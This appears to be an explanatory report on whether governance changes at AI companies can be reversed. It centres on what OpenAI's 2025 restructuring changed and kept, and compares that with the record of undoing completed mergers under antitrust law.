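# How reversible are governance changes at AI companies after investment and integration?

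## What does it mean to reverse a governance change?

Some AI companies began with limits on their owners built into their legal form. A charity controlled the company, investors' profits were capped, or a trust had the right to appoint directors. Such limits are structural commitments. Removing one requires changing the company's charter, share terms or contracts with investors, whereas management can rewrite a policy, such as a promise to test products before release, on its own.

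AI companies sometimes remove governance restrictions they had adopted. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started as a charity in 2015. In October 2025 it carried out a recapitalization (an exchange of old ownership interests for new ones) that ended the ceiling on investors' profits but left the charity in control. Reversing a change like this is difficult in practice because new investors have paid for shares on the new terms and partners have signed contracts with the new company. Whether a court, a regulator or the charity could still restore the old arrangement depends a good deal on what counts as restoring it.

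### How a charity controls a company

A charity has no owners. It may earn money, but it cannot pay out its surplus to the people who run it, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. The surplus must serve the charity's stated purpose. Rose Chan Loui, who writes on nonprofit law, describes that purpose as a binding commitment to the public that the law makes hard to abandon. A state official can act for the people the charity exists to help. In Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, that official is the attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the charity's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

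*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by law professors Eldar and Ørberg, defines nonprofit control as owning a for-profit subsidiary and having decisive influence over its operations, usually through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. The paper identifies two motives for control. Some charities, such as the foundations behind Rolex and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, want a steady income to give away. Others want the business itself to pursue a social mission, and the paper places OpenAI before 2025 in this group. The motive matters for reversal because money can make up for a lost right if the charity wanted income, but mostly cannot if it wanted to steer the company.

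American tax law discourages some of these arrangements. A private foundation, typically a charity that gets most of its money from one donor or a few, faces a tax of up to 200% if it holds more than 20% of a business and does not sell the excess in time. Other charities face few such limits. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, so the limit does not apply.

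An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits in the same proportion, but a company can separate the two by issuing different classes of share. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* shows that the foundation's holding company had 28.05% of the share capital and 77.28% of the votes in November 2024. The foundation used those votes a year later. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on new directors. The board wanted a limited renewal, while the foundation wanted a much wider one. Citing the foundation's majority of the votes, the board called a special shareholders' meeting. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported on November 14 that seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at the meeting and that replacements were elected.

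A company can also create a class of shares solely to give the holder control. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds Class N stock in OpenAI alongside its ordinary shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and the Foundation, the holder of Class N stock appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the company needs the holder's written approval to change its stated mission. The Foundation could in principle sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

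### Profit caps and public benefit corporations

A profit cap limits how much an investor can earn, and any returns above the cap go to the charity. OpenAI (2019) introduced one when it created its for-profit arm. It set the cap at 100 times the investment for first-round investors and expected lower multiples in later rounds. TechCrunch calculated at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after $1 billion in returns. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive $2 billion.

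A cap on investors' returns has an effect only if the company succeeds so enormously that returns would exceed the cap. This makes the cap hard to price, and hard to compensate for once it is removed. A cap also doesn't determine who runs the company, since a firm could cap its investors' returns and still let them elect the board.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty than usual. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but the first ruling on what this duty requires of directors came only in July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital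 Management L.P*.

The company in that case had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the directors' committee had not properly checked the market for a better deal. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge dismissed the suit, concluding that PBC directors have no such duty because the statute requires them to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that he relied on a safe harbor in the statute, under which a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person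 of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

That wide latitude protects a board that leans toward its investors as well as one that leans toward the mission. Enforcement is also weak. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public whom the company promises to benefit. PBC status therefore allows a company to put its mission first but does little to require it, and it is a poor substitute for a charity that can dismiss the board.

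### Four layers of a company's structure

A restructuring can change several things at once, some of which are much easier to reverse than others. These fall roughly into four layers.

Control rights determine who appoints the directors and whose consent the company needs for major steps. Economic rights, including any profit cap, determine who gets the money. Assets and people are the company's computers, code, trained models and staff, along with the contracts that tie them to other firms. Rules of conduct govern how whoever is in charge must behave. For example, OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

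The layers can change separately. Patagonia, the American clothing company, has completely separated control from economic rights. One nonprofit receives the profits, while a special kind of trust manages the business and holds it to its environmental aims. OpenAI's recapitalization changed economic rights more than any other layer.

Control rights and economic rights are set out in legal documents, so a charter amendment or a court order could rewrite them in a day, although investors who paid for the current terms would object. Assets and people can change without any vote on governance, as when staff leave, engineers merge two code bases, or a supplier signs a ten-year contract. The result is usually called entanglement, a mixture of assets, staff, contracts and technology that makes later separation costly. Rules of conduct are the easiest layer to add, because a regulator can negotiate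 them without any shares changing hands.

### Three degrees of restoration

Restoration also comes in degrees. Formal restoration returns the legal right to its former holder. Working restoration gives the right the effect it used to have. Monetary restoration pays the former holder the value of the right in cash but does not return the right itself.

Suppose a charity called Lantern controls an AI company and employs a dozen people who read the company's safety reports and talk to its engineers. In a restructuring, Lantern gives up its right to appoint the company's directors. Its staff take jobs at the company, and the reports stop coming. Four years later, a court gives the right back. Lantern's board now consists of volunteers who meet once a quarter. The only candidates they know of are on a list from the company's chief executive, so they appoint those people. Lantern has formal restoration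 but very little working restoration. If the court had instead ordered the company to pay Lantern $2 billion, that would have been monetary restoration. Lantern could have done a lot of good with the money, but it still couldn't have appointed the directors.

Lantern's trouble fits a model by Aghion and Tirole (1997). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal (here the charity) and an agent (the company's management) must choose a project. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. The principal picks her own favorite if she is informed and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The agent's proposal therefore prevails when only the agent is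 informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose management is informed 90% of the time. While Lantern has its staff, it is informed 80% of the time, and management's proposal goes through in 18% of decisions. After the staff are gone, Lantern is informed 10% of the time, and management's proposal goes through in 81% of decisions, even though Lantern's legal right is the same.

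How much the charity loses depends on how far its aims differ from management's. Aghion and Tirole write the principal's expected payoff, before the cost of gathering information, as *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. *B* is the value to the principal of her favorite project, and *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favorite. If *α* is 0.9, so that the two want nearly the same things, Lantern's payoff drops from 0.96*B* to 0.83*B* when its staff leave. If *α* is 0.2, it drops from 0.84*B* to 0.26*B*. Restoring formal control alone is therefore worth least when the charity and management disagree, and such disagreement is the main reason to have charity control.

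The model may overstate the principal's ability to inform herself, since she decides how much effort to put into learning, whereas a charity may depend on the company for access to information. The agreement between California and OpenAI addresses this. It requires the company to give the chair of the charity's safety committee whatever information the company's board regularly receives, and to supply the staff and resources that the charity reasonably needs, free of charge. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, suggests that how OpenAI carries out the terms could matter more than the legal outcome. The Novo Nordisk foundation plainly had working control in 2025, because it had its own view of who should sit on the board and enough votes to insist on it.

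### Why completed mergers are a useful comparison

AI companies are too young to have much of a record of restoring lost commitments, but antitrust law has struggled for about a century with a similar problem, how to undo completed mergers. American agencies can challenge a merger at any time after it closes, according to a note from the United States to other governments, published as the OECD's *Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022). Most American merger cases once concerned deals that had already closed. Because the litigation dragged on, Congress required companies to give advance notice of certain deals, so that the agencies could act before the firms combined their assets and staff.

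Mergers and governance changes follow much the same sequence. A legal change takes effect, the business reorganizes around it, outsiders invest in reliance on it, and then someone asks a court or an agency to undo it. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) gives the example of Facebook, which bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, did not oppose the purchase at the time. When it sued years later, Facebook had already built WhatsApp deep into its own platform.

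Delay gives regulators more evidence. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Disentangling Consummated Mergers* (2022) notes that an authority reviewing a completed merger can see how it affected the market, but that a breakup tends to be easier when less time has passed. An attorney general who waits to see whether a restructured AI company neglects its mission would face the same tradeoff, with more evidence each year but probably less ability to act on it.

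Antitrust also distinguishes between structural and conduct remedies. A structural remedy changes who owns or controls something. Apart from blocking a merger outright, the main kind is divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of a business or assets. A conduct (or behavioral) remedy leaves ownership alone and sets rules for how the merged firm must act, for instance by capping its prices or making it supply its rivals. According to *Merger remedies* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a structural remedy typically makes a clean break, whereas a conduct remedy often needs continuing supervision. This is one reason agencies tend to prefer structural remedies. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, calling behavioral remedies "often difficult or impossible for the Commission to enforce effectively".

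The line between structural and behavioral remedies is blurry, but the CMA's test for intellectual property also applies well to charities. The CMA treats an exclusive, irrevocable patent license as structural. If the licensee must keep relying on the patent's owner for updates or know-how, the CMA treats the remedy as behavioral, because a material link between the two firms remains. By that test, a charity's right to appoint directors looks structural on paper, but it has some of the weakness of a behavioral remedy if the charity relies on the company for its staff and information.

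The CMA also sets a demanding standard for success, because it starts by looking for a remedy that makes competition as effective as it would have been without the merger. This amounts to working restoration. If a divestiture order splits off a business that then fails, as Kwoka and Valletti found that many do, the restoration is only formal.

The comparison is imperfect because a merger joins two businesses that used to run separately, while a recapitalization rearranges the claims on a single business that may never have had separate parts. The merger record is weak evidence about AI companies until someone checks the comparison against what would have to be separated at one.

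## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring change, and what did it keep?

Until October 28, 2025, the board of OpenAI's charity managed the company. Since then, the company has had its own board, which the charity appoints, and investors' profits have not been capped. OpenAI had first proposed ending the charity's control entirely. The charity is clearly worse off than under the old structure, but clearly better off than it would have been under that proposal.

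### From a managed subsidiary to a separate company

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need far more money for computing power than donors would give. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California, describes the terms. The charity transferred assets to the new company in return for a capped stake that matched an independent valuation of those assets, plus the right to whatever was left after investors and employees reached their caps. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

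The for-profit arm later became a limited liability company, a form that lets the owners set the managers' duties by agreement. Not For Private Gain pointed out in a May 2025 letter that OpenAI's operating agreement put the charitable mission above all else. OpenAI had also promised that the charity would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had licensed its technology to Microsoft, its largest outside investor, but the license excluded AGI.

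In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business on its own. The charity would have become a minority shareholder and hired staff to work on causes such as health care, education and science. Press reports put its planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates this as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

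OpenAI dropped part of the plan in May 2025 and announced that the charity would stay in control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) report that it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking with state officials. It may also have wanted to prevent a takeover. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival, had bid $97.4 billion for the charity's assets in February. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly for that purpose.

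The May plan kept the charity's power to appoint directors but left those directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The final terms added an exception for safety and security. The table compares the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome, using the four layers from the previous section.

| Layer | 2019–2025 company | December 2024 proposal | Outcome of October 28, 2025 |
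|---|---|---|---|
| Control: who runs the business | The charity's board | The PBC's board, with the charity as a minority shareholder | The PBC's board, which the charity appoints |
| Control: mission and profit | The mission comes first | At best, directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
| Control: AGI | The charity governs it | No provision | No separate right for the charity |
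| Economic: the charity's stake | About 2%, according to press reports | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |
| Economic: returns above the caps | All go to the charity | No caps | No caps |
| Assets: Microsoft's license | Excludes AGI | No provision | Can include AGI |
| Conduct: OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | In OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles | No commitment | Still in the Charter, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
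| Conduct: state oversight | Through the charity's control of the company | Almost none over the company | Through the charity's remaining powers and 20 written concessions |

### What the charity lost

The charity's biggest loss of control was over business decisions. Its board used to be able to make any of them itself, but now it chooses the directors who make them. Those directors may weigh the mission against profit, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the two could conflict and the directors would not have to put the mission first.

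It is less clear how much working control the charity lost as a result. Its board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the American consumer group Public Citizen argues that OpenAI has functioned as a for-profit company since at least then, with the charity's control largely a formality. If that is right, going back to the 2019 documents would give the charity back a power it already had trouble using.

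The rules for dismissing the chief executive also became stricter. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's account of court documents, reports that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. Altman is the only employee among the company's nine directors, so six of the other eight would have to agree. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, so the rule would delay a dismissal more than prevent it.

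The Foundation also no longer has a special right to govern AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI, and Microsoft would have had no claim to it. Microsoft's license no longer has a general exclusion for AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods still end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

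Ending the profit caps took away the charity's claim to most of the company's value in the event of enormous success. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to a combined $1 trillion, an invented figure. If the company were worth less than that, the charity would have received little under the old terms, whereas it now owns about 26% of the company. Above $1 trillion, the charity would have received roughly all the additional value under the old terms. It is therefore worse off under the new terms if the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion, or 1.35 times the caps, and the difference grows by 74 cents with every extra dollar of value. These figures ignore the charity's small capped stake under the old terms and its new warrant.

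*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an analysis by the critical newsletter Obsolete, uses assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to value an OpenAI that had built AGI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps on investors' returns, Microsoft would have kept less than 1% of that, and the charity would have received the overwhelming majority. The charity's 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. The estimate is very speculative, but the caps were meant for outcomes this extreme. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied in 2025, so outsiders cannot calculate how valuable the company would have to be for the charity to receive more under the caps than from its stake.

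### What the charity kept or gained

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from its Class N stock, which may be a single share. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) calls it "a special share", and *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post on the company's registration, lists 17,870,000,001 authorized common shares.

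The Foundation alone can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them with other shareholders. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Under Not For Private Gain's reading of Article V of the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three of the current nine directors. Obsolete, which obtained and published the certificate, described both powers as the Foundation's alone, which is wrong about removal.

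Shareholders would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for anyone removed. But if it sold its ordinary shares, it would lose its best protection against removals.

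When the company issues new shares, the Foundation's ordinary stake shrinks as a percentage, but its Class N control does not. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 would have reduced the stake to about 22% if all the money bought new shares. The stake would still have been worth more than before, about $190 billion, because the round valued the company at $852 billion.

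The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. According to OpenAI, the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the higher the price goes above that. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing, so it would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out, and more still if it issues new shares.

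OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers. If it covers *N* shares at a set price *K*, and the company settles it in shares without the Foundation paying cash, the Foundation would receive *N*(*P* − *K*)/*P* shares at a market price of *P*. That is half of *N* when *P* is twice *K*, and zero when *P* equals *K*. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. Either the warrant works differently from this formula or the report was imprecise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

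Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be better. As OpenAI describes it, the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed release helps the Foundation only if the gain lasts until 2040. But the warrant still rewards the Foundation for extreme growth at the company whose safety it oversees.

The Foundation kept the most power over safety. Under Article III of the certificate, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice.

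The scope of these powers is uncertain. Aguilar and Bracy note that the certificate does not define "safety and security". The committee's right to approve company actions comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, and its wider authority comes from a board resolution of September 15, 2024. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both documents.

The two boards also overlap heavily. At closing, every Foundation director except Kolter was due to sit on the company's board too. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, says that two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board, following the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's board, the other nine would be voting on their own seats.

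### The agreements with California and Delaware

California and Delaware both attached conditions to their decisions not to object to the recapitalization. California's are in its memorandum with the Foundation, and Delaware's are in a separate statement of no objection with largely the same terms. The memorandum lists the changes the company can't make without the Foundation's written consent. It also lists changes that the Foundation must tell California's attorney general about at least 21 days before agreeing to them.

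| Change | Foundation's written consent | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the company's mission | Required | Required |
| Selling control of the company | Required | Required |
| Selling material assets | Required | Only if control changes |
| Reducing the rights of Class N stock | Required if the change falls disproportionately on Class N | Required if the reduction is material |
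| Issuing more Class N stock | Required | Only if it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Creating other shares that vote on electing directors | Required, with exceptions for Class B stock | Only if it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Amending the rule on safety and security in Article III | Required | Not listed by name |
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Required | Not listed |
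| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |
| Giving up the Class N stock | The Foundation's board decides | Not listed by name, but probably a change of control |

Neither list includes ordinary fundraising. The company doesn't need the Foundation's consent to dilute its stake by selling new shares, as long as those shares carry no right to vote for directors.

The 21-day notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate but no explicit veto. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it is complete. To stop a change, he would presumably have to go to court under his general powers over charities, which the memorandum reserves. He might also learn late that the Foundation had agreed to weaken the safety rule. The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority,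 but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

The agreement has no expiry date and ends only if both the attorney general and the charity consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied all the material facts, so a serious omission could allow the state to object after all.

The arrangement's weak point is that it depends on the Foundation keeping its Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock, and the clauses on appointing directors and on written consent apply only while the Foundation holds it. The board could therefore make those clauses ineffective without ending the agreement, although its directors owe duties to the mission and the attorney general could challenge a surrender that breached those duties. A stock market listing may put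 the arrangement under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive it.

### Did OpenAI need the change?

OpenAI's main argument was that it could not otherwise raise enough money. In its letter to California, it noted that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and that Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI could not offer investors or employees ordinary shares. According to the letter, many potential investors declined for that reason, and those who did invest made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. Altman added that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were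 many competitors.

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago quoted by Obsolete, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment hardly constrains fundraising. Obsolete adds that investors who pushed to remove the caps must have thought OpenAI had a real chance of reaching them.

The funding record does not show whether OpenAI had to remove its caps on investor returns to raise money. It raised money at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 with the caps still in place, so they did not keep all investors away. Those investors insisted on a restructuring, but they may have been willing to invest without one. The $122 billion round in 2026 suggests that ordinary shares are easier to sell, but we don't know how much OpenAI would have raised without them.

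OpenAI and its critics also disagree about what the charity legally owned. OpenAI's letter describes the charitable assets as mainly financial interests in the company, which the charity would exchange for a large stake in the new one. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from April 2025, argues that control over AGI is central to the charitable purpose, so giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. *An Open Letter* was responding to the December 2024 proposal, and its objection is weaker against the final restructuring, which preserved the charity's power to appoint directors. The objection still applies to the charity's loss of the right to govern AGI, because shares are a poor substitute for that right.

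The price is also in dispute. Aguilar and Bracy write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the charity received fair value. OpenAI replies on its website that independent financial advisers advised the charity's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Neither fact settles whether 26% was enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that control alone should have been worth 20% to 40% of the company. That estimate would fit the December 2024 proposal better than the final deal, in which the charity kept much of its control. Checking the price would require the old profit caps and the terms of the warrant, and OpenAI has disclosed neither in full.

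### Which losses could an amendment restore?

Amendments to the company's certificate and bylaws could restore most of the lost control rights. Amending Article III of the certificate could put the mission first in every decision, as the old operating agreement did. Amending Article V could end the shareholders' power to remove directors, and changing the bylaws could make the chief executive easier to dismiss. The company's board and shareholders would normally have to approve changes to the certificate, so the Foundation could not make them alone, though it does choose the board.

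OpenAI could in principle restore the profit caps too, because they are set by share terms, but investors who have paid for shares without caps would object.

OpenAI has only partial control over the right to govern AGI. The company could write the charity's role into its certificate of incorporation, but it would need Microsoft's agreement to exclude AGI from Microsoft's license again. Even then, Microsoft would keep whatever it had already learned from OpenAI's research.

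No amendment would provide the Foundation with directors who are independent of the company, or with staff who can check what the company's managers tell those directors. In November 2023 the charity had every formal power it needed, and it still reinstated Altman within days of firing him.

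## How often has undoing a completed merger worked?

American agencies have tried to undo completed mergers often enough for researchers to study the results. The studies cover few cases and mostly measure whether the separated business survived, which is easier to observe than whether competition recovered. In the most complete recent data, not much more than half of the separated businesses survived.

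### American cases since 2001

*Confronting Consummated Mergers*, by the economists Kwoka and Valletti, covers all 48 actions that the FTC and the Department of Justice took against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. They examined what prompted each action, which remedy the agency used and whether it worked. Only two cases ended with structural remedies alone, while most ended with a mix of structural and conduct remedies. The longer an agency had waited, the more likely it was to settle for conduct remedies alone.

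Kwoka and Valletti checked whether the divested assets were still in the market two to four years later, and in 44% of cases they were gone. The economists could not tell whether the remedies in the other cases had restored competition, so on this evidence at most 56% succeeded.

The 44% failure rate is inexact because Kwoka and Valletti do not give the number of cases behind it in their abstract or published summary. The abstract reports survival in "barely half of cases" and mentions 48 mergers, and 21 of 48 is 43.75%, so the base may be all 48. But a company that only accepted rules of conduct presumably sold nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that this was true of 12 companies. If the 21 failures were all sales, then 21 of 36 sales failed, or 58%. If the 21 included the 12 companies with nothing to sell, only 9 of 36 sales failed, or 25%. Failure is common either way, but 44% would be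 a poor forecast for any particular case.

Survival is also a weak test of whether undoing a merger worked. Suppose two companies each sell 40% of a country's insulin pumps, and they merge. Five years later, an agency makes the merged company sell one factory and one brand. The buyer keeps the factory running but never gets above 5% of sales, and prices stay as high as the merger made them. The assets have survived, but patients are no better off, so this is formal restoration with very little working restoration. However, measuring competition directly is difficult. Charles River Associates' *Breaking up mergers after the fact* (2023) points out that the effects of an old merger are hard to separate from other changes in the market since.

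An exit also doesn't always mean that the remedy failed, because some businesses would have closed anyway. A fairer test is to compare divested businesses with similar ones that were not sold under an order, as Shimamoto (2026) did for American grocery stores. Divested stores were 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points more likely to close within a year, against a normal rate of 8% to 10%. Over three years, the gap was 4.6 to 6.9 points. Either forced sales damage stores or companies tend to sell their weaker ones.

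### What went with survival

Kwoka and Valletti found that divested assets were more likely to last if the companies had notified the agency of the merger in advance and if the agency had acted soon after it. They were also more likely to last if the buyer was an independent third party rather than a start-up or the original owner. The last finding is discouraging for anyone who wants to restore an AI company's old structure, since that would usually mean returning a right to the charity that gave it up. But the comparison is loose, because a charity may have given up a right under pressure and still want it, whereas a company that sold a business may have lost interest in it or the means to run it.

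None of these associations has to be causal. Agencies may act faster in the easy cases. Suppose simple mergers can be undone successfully 80% of the time and complex ones 30% of the time, however quickly the agency acts. If an agency acts quickly in 16 simple cases and 4 complex ones, and slowly in 4 simple cases and 16 complex ones, about 14 of the 20 quick cases will succeed (70%) but only about 8 of the 20 slow ones (40%). Acting quickly would then appear to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

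The other two associations have similar problems. A healthy business attracts better buyers, so the buyer's independence may partly reflect the quality of the business. Companies must report large mergers but not most small ones, so the notified deals probably involved larger and healthier businesses. The agencies also hear about notified deals sooner, which makes it hard to separate the effect of notification from the effect of speed. With at most 48 cases, it is hard to adjust for all these factors.

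Still, delay probably does some harm. Staff leave and factories close while a case goes on, and some of the older cases were very long.

### Earlier studies

In 1969, the economist Kenneth Elzinga published *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?*, a study of 39 orders concerning mergers from before 1960. According to Davidson and Licker's *A Study of the Commission's Divestiture Process* (1999), 35 of the orders failed to establish an independent competitor in good time. Davidson and Licker also cite a 1982 dissertation by R. Rogowsky, who rated more than 80% of 104 orders from 1969 to 1980 as unsuccessful. In both studies, the sale came on average more than five years after the merger. Few orders that slow could count as timely, so Elzinga's failure rate partly reflects how long litigation took.

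The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 introduced advance notice of mergers, which let antitrust agencies insist that companies agree, before a merger closed, to sell an overlapping business. Most later studies of divestiture therefore concern businesses that the merging companies had never combined. These studies show how well a forced sale can go when there is comparatively little to undo.

One of these studies, by Davidson and Licker for the FTC, covers 35 orders from fiscal years 1990 to 1994, under which 50 buyers acquired assets. The FTC's staff interviewed 37 of the buyers and counted a sale as a success if the buyer had started operating in the market reasonably quickly and was able to compete there. By that test, 28 of the 37 sales (76%) succeeded. The study did not try to establish whether competition had returned to its old level, but its test was a little stricter than whether the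 business survived. The staff counted two viable businesses as failures, one because it was in the wrong market and the other because it was not independent of the seller.

If the other 13 buyers had all failed, the success rate would be 56%, and if they had all succeeded, it would be 82%. The true rate was probably below 76%, because buyers that have gone out of business are harder to interview. But ordinary acquisitions often disappoint too. Davidson and Licker cite one study in which buyers regarded about a third of their voluntary acquisitions as failures, and another in which companies later sold off more than half.

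Sales of ongoing businesses, which came with customers and could keep trading the next day, succeeded more often than sales of selected assets, such as a patent license, a brand or some equipment. The success rates were 86% (19 of 22) and 60% (9 of 15). With so few sales, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time even if both kinds were equally likely to succeed. A difference is plausible, though, because a buyer of selected assets has to supply the rest of the business itself.

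The FTC (2017) repeated the exercise for 89 orders from 2006 to 2012, which affected 400 markets. Most of these orders also came before the merger closed. The FTC used case studies for 50 of them, interviewing nearly 200 businesses and collecting sales data from almost as many. Paul Weiss (2017), a law firm, summarizes the results for the rest. In the 15 orders that FTC staff studied by questionnaire, 39 of 43 divested businesses were still in the market. In the 24 orders concerning drug companies, 75% of the 60 divested drugs that had already been on sale remained on the market.

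| Study | Cases | When the remedy came | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzinga | 39 orders on mergers from before 1960 | After closing | Independent competitor established in good time | 4 of 39 passed |
| Rogowsky | 104 orders, 1969–1980 | After closing | Author's rating | Under 20% successful |
| Davidson and Licker | 37 sales under orders of 1990–1994 | Mostly before closing | Buyer able to operate and compete | 28 of 37 passed |
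| FTC, by questionnaire | 43 businesses under orders of 2006–2012 | Mostly before closing | Still in the market | 39 of 43 passed |
| FTC, drugs | 60 drugs under orders of 2006–2012 | Mostly before closing | Still in the market | 75% passed |
| Kwoka and Valletti | 48 actions, 2001–2023 | After closing | Assets still in the market after two to four years | About 56% passed |

The FTC's acting chairman said in the agency's announcement that its remedies protect or restore competition "in the vast majority of cases". *Despite Success, Merger Remedies Face Increased Skepticism at Antitrust Agencies*, an article from the think tank American Action Forum, describes "overwhelming success". The figures support some optimism about sales that companies agree to before merging, but they provide little evidence about undoing a merger that closed years ago.

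Remedies that came after closing did worse in every period, but the table does not cleanly compare early and late action because the tests and the kinds of merger differ. The agencies' methods also improved. In fiscal 1979, only one of the ten sets of assets that the FTC ordered companies to sell had to be kept separate until the sale, and no order let the FTC appoint a trustee to sell the assets if the company missed its deadline. Both measures became more common in the 1980s. Better methods may be one reason Kwoka and Valletti's cases turned out better than Elzinga's.

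### The seller's incentives

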